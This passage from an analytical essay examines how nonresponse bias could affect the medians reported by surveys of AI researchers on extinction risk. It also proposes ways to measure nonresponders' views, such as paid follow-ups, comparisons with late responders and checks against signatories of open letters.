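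The median could also be too low. The median for everyone invited would be at least 10% if more than half of them would have given at least 10%. Since 38% of responders did, people with that view would have to be only about 61% as likely to respond as others. A weaker effect would be enough to push the median down than to push it up.

Many people answer 5%, so if the share answering 5% or more fell below half, the median would drop to a smaller round number. Grace and colleagues report that the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues had a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. A fall from 5% to 2% would weaken the headline result, but the typical researcher would still see some chance of an extremely bad outcome.

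The newer median is less secure. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but this doubling deserves little weight. In 2023, 47% of responders had already answered at least 10%, so a rise of about three percentage points in that share was enough to double the median. When the 2024 team pooled all three versions of the question, 51% of responders gave at least 10%. With a 10% response rate, the share among everyone invited would be under half if nonresponders were just over one percentage point less likely to give that answer.

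Whatever the nonresponse bias, the survey shows that some AI researchers are worried about existential risk. Grace says in the FAQ that she ran it partly because people have often assumed nobody who works in AI is. In 2023, more than 1,500 published researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and about 1,000 gave it at least 10%. These are counts of actual answers, so answers from the 15,700 people who did not respond could not have lowered them.

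### Finding out what nonresponders think

A survey team could measure the attitudes of nonresponders by offering a random sample of them a much larger payment to answer one question from the main survey, in the same words. To distinguish a share of 57.8% from one of 48.6%, the team would need about 230 answers. At $200 each, these would cost $46,000, a third of the 2023 payments.

The answers would be useful only if a large part of the sample replied. Müller and Bostrom got three replies from 28 people. If 230 out of 460 sampled nonresponders replied, they could represent half of all nonresponders, and the survey would in effect cover 57.5% of everyone invited instead of 15%. If these 230 gave the same answers as the original responders, the median would stay at 5% or higher as long as at least 39% of the remaining researchers gave at least 5%. Grace similarly suggests in the FAQ paying some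 people much more than $50 and estimating the effect.

AI Impacts has made one attempt to ask nonresponders for their reasons, through a link it gave in 2024 to people who wanted to decline. Twelve people used it, out of the many thousands who did not respond. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One was apparently concerned about campaigns to slow AI progress, and the other about long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Both seem to be the kind of people whose absence would make the survey overstate how worried researchers are.

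Grace thinks the replies suggest that opinion might explain about 10% of nonresponse, but doubts it is that much and says the effect would be small anyway. The 2023 figures give some support to that. If 10% of nonresponders had stayed away because of sceptical views, all of them would have given less than 5%, and the rest were like the responders, 52.9% of everyone invited would have given at least 5%, so the median would still be at least 5%. But two out of twelve replies is 17%, and at that rate the share would be 49.6%, which would put the median below 5%. The twelve replies are compatible with anything from 2% to 48%, too wide a range to settle whether the median would hold. Grace also notes that "don't have time" may hide an opinion, because a more concerned person might have found the time.

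The surveys already provide some evidence about reluctant people. The 2022 response rate roughly doubled after reminders, so about half of that year's responders had ignored the first invitation. If late responders were less worried than early ones, nonresponders might be less worried still. In 2023, comparing the earlier half of the 2,778 responders with the later half could detect a difference of about five points. The pilot groups allow another test because one was initially offered no payment, and people who respond only for money are less likely to be motivated by concern. But each pilot group had only about 1,000 addresses, so if 100 people responded in each, a gap would have to be about 20 points to show up reliably. The 2023 paper reports neither comparison. Both assume that people who never answer resemble those who answer late, which may be true of busy people but not of those who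 object to the survey.

Some researchers who were invited in 2023 but didn't respond had answered the 2022 survey, so their earlier views are on record. If AI Impacts can still link the two rounds, it could check whether these researchers had been less worried than those who answered again. The check would cover only people who had been willing to respond once.

Public statements could show the views of people who have never answered a survey. A team could sample responders and nonresponders, search their papers, talks, interviews and social media posts for views on AI risk, and have coders rate these without knowing who had responded. The main problem is that most researchers have probably never written about the subject. If one in ten had, a sample of 400 would yield only 40 people, and those who speak publicly may not be typical of the rest.

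Open letters would be quicker to check. Grace and colleagues mention two widely signed 2023 letters on AI safety, one from the Future of Life Institute and one from the Center for AI Safety. Both appeared months before the survey, and a team could compare the signatories with its entire invitation list. If 1% of the 18,459 people invited had signed, that would be about 185 people, and about 28 of them would have responded at the average rate. If signatories were 1.4 times as likely as average to respond, about 39 would have done so, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The comparison would be a sensitive test for over-response by the most worried people, but it would reveal little about sceptics, who are hard to tell apart from people who never saw the letters.

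Since Müller and Bostrom's follow-up in 2012–13, no team surveying AI researchers appears to have published opinions collected from its nonresponders. The nearest attempts are the twelve replies in 2024 and the Delphi team's judgment, based on nonresponders' published work. That judgment concerned research on forecasting, not the risk of catastrophe.
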